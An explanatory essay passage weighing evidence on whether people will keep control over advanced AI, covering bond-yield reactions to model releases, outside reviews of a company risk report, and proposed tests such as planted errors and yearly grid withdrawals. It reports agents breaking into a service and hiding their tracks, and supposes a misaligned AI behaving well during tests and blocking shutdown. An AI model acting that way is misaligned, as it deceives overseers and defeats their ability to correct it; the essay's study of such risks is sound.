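Low interest rates may show only that investors doubt transformative AI will come soon. They are not evidence that people would control it. An investor who was certain that AI would take over in 80 years would accept the same low rate as one who expected AI to remain a tool forever.

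The link between AI and interest rates is also more complicated than the formula. Uncertainty about the future can make people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly led to goods that nobody can buy today, such as drugs that slow ageing, people might save up for them even though they expected to be richer.

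Bond prices do seem to react to AI, but in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the paper's July 2026 version, long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

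In a simple model, a fall of this size means that investors either lowered their forecast of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi count both extinction and the end of scarcity as extreme outcomes, because money would be worthless in either. It would be odd for investors to conclude from faster AI progress that both had become less likely.

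Yields might also fall because AI profits go to rich households that save most of what they earn, and the extra saving lowers interest rates. Good news about AI might also make the government's debt look safer. Björkegren (2026), as summarised by Andrews and Farboodi, found that yields fell when companies released proprietary models but rose when developers released models that anyone could download. This fits the idea that investors care who will own the gains, but it is not evidence of whether AI will obey the owners.

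Comparing asset prices does not reveal whether investors fear extinction. Suppose one investment will pay $100 in 2050 and another will pay $200. A 30% chance that nobody will be alive to collect cuts both prices by 30%, so the second still costs twice as much as the first. As Andrews and Farboodi show, such price ratios depend only on futures in which money still has value. High prices for AI shares relative to bonds therefore reflect the profits investors expect in futures where profits still matter.

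### Why control today is weak evidence about stronger AI

People can still switch off today's AI systems, and no system has taken over anything important for long. How reassuring this is depends on the reason for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

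Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

People would be in charge today whether current models were aligned or merely too weak to take over, so the fact that people are in charge barely helps to distinguish the two. It is good evidence about models of the same strength, but poor evidence about the much stronger systems in takeover scenarios, because limited capability would no longer be a safeguard.

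That safeguard may already be weakening. A second METR team, which had much more access to Anthropic's private data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. The team agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automating AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for that risk.

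Anthropic acknowledges that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all of its behaviour, but if one did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe. The reassurance therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent, which is the hardest thing to verify.

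Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who think people will stay in control, reply in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI misbehaviour comes to light long before it can do serious harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, they covered their tracks badly, and the public reacted fiercely although the damage was small. If abilities grow gradually, a series of such failures would give companies time to improve their controls. They believe known methods would have prevented the break-in, and they are cautiously optimistic that controls can keep pace with capabilities if companies invest enough.

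They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still testing a model, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. Their prediction about visible warnings has held up better than their prediction about how companies would behave, but their optimism depends on both.

Known incidents also give a biased picture of AI systems. If an agent hid its tracks well, its misbehavior would not be among them, so the known cases make AI look clumsy. Companies can partly correct for this by training some models to misbehave secretly and counting how many their monitors catch. If monitors caught 95% of these models one year and 60% of more capable ones the next, warnings would be getting less reliable even if the number of known incidents was falling.

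### Observations that would separate the views

Testing whether people can still take decisions back from AI would provide more useful evidence. Amadori and colleagues describe a route to loss of control in which AI becomes so enmeshed in infrastructure that people are hesitant or unable to shut it down. Only inability meets the second condition for AI domination, because people who merely hesitate are still in charge, even if a shutdown would do harm.

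| What to observe | Sign that people keep control | Sign that AI domination is approaching |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to take a task back from AI | Staff can do the work within days | Each attempt takes longer, and eventually one fails |
| Errors that testers plant in AI advice | Officials catch most of them | Officials approve nearly all of them |
| Money and computers that AI directs without human approval | A person can freeze them | Nobody can, or only another AI system can |
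| Repeal of a law that gives AI authority | Decisions change accordingly | AI systems carry on as before |
| The way misbehaviour comes to light | Monitoring finds it early | People find it late and by accident |

Planting errors in AI recommendations is a better test of whether officials check them than measuring the share they accept. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 recommendations a year, and testers have altered 100 of them so that they are clearly wrong. Officials who accept all the good advice and catch 90 of the errors approve 99.1% of the total. Officials who accept all the good advice but catch only five errors approve 99.95%. The approval rates are almost identical, but the second group is hardly checking anything.

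The amount of money under AI direction is a similarly poor guide. An AI system that trades a billion dollars a day is under human control if its bank will freeze the account on a manager's order. An AI with one million dollars that no person or court could freeze would be more worrying, especially if it could use the money to rent computers and run more copies of itself. Regulators could ask companies to report the assets their AI systems direct without approval and the share of those assets that a named person has recently frozen in a test.

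A power company could test whether it can still withdraw AI by running its grid without it for one night a year. If engineers needed an hour to take over in the first year, needed a day in the third and failed in the sixth, the company would have lost control of that function, even if the power supply had been reliable between tests. One such failure would not mean that AI dominated a society. The same result in the tax office, the courts and the army would be much stronger evidence, particularly if officials had tried to restore human control and the AI systems had prevented it.

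Success in these tests is harder to interpret than failure. A misaligned AI that expected to gain more power later would have every reason to hand back control of the grid during the test, just as Agent-4 in *AI 2027* behaves well while its overseers can still replace it. Unannounced tests would help, as would testers who do not rely on the AI being tested for information. The tests would also protect against gradual AI domination, in which no system hides anything and the main danger is that people forget how to do the work.
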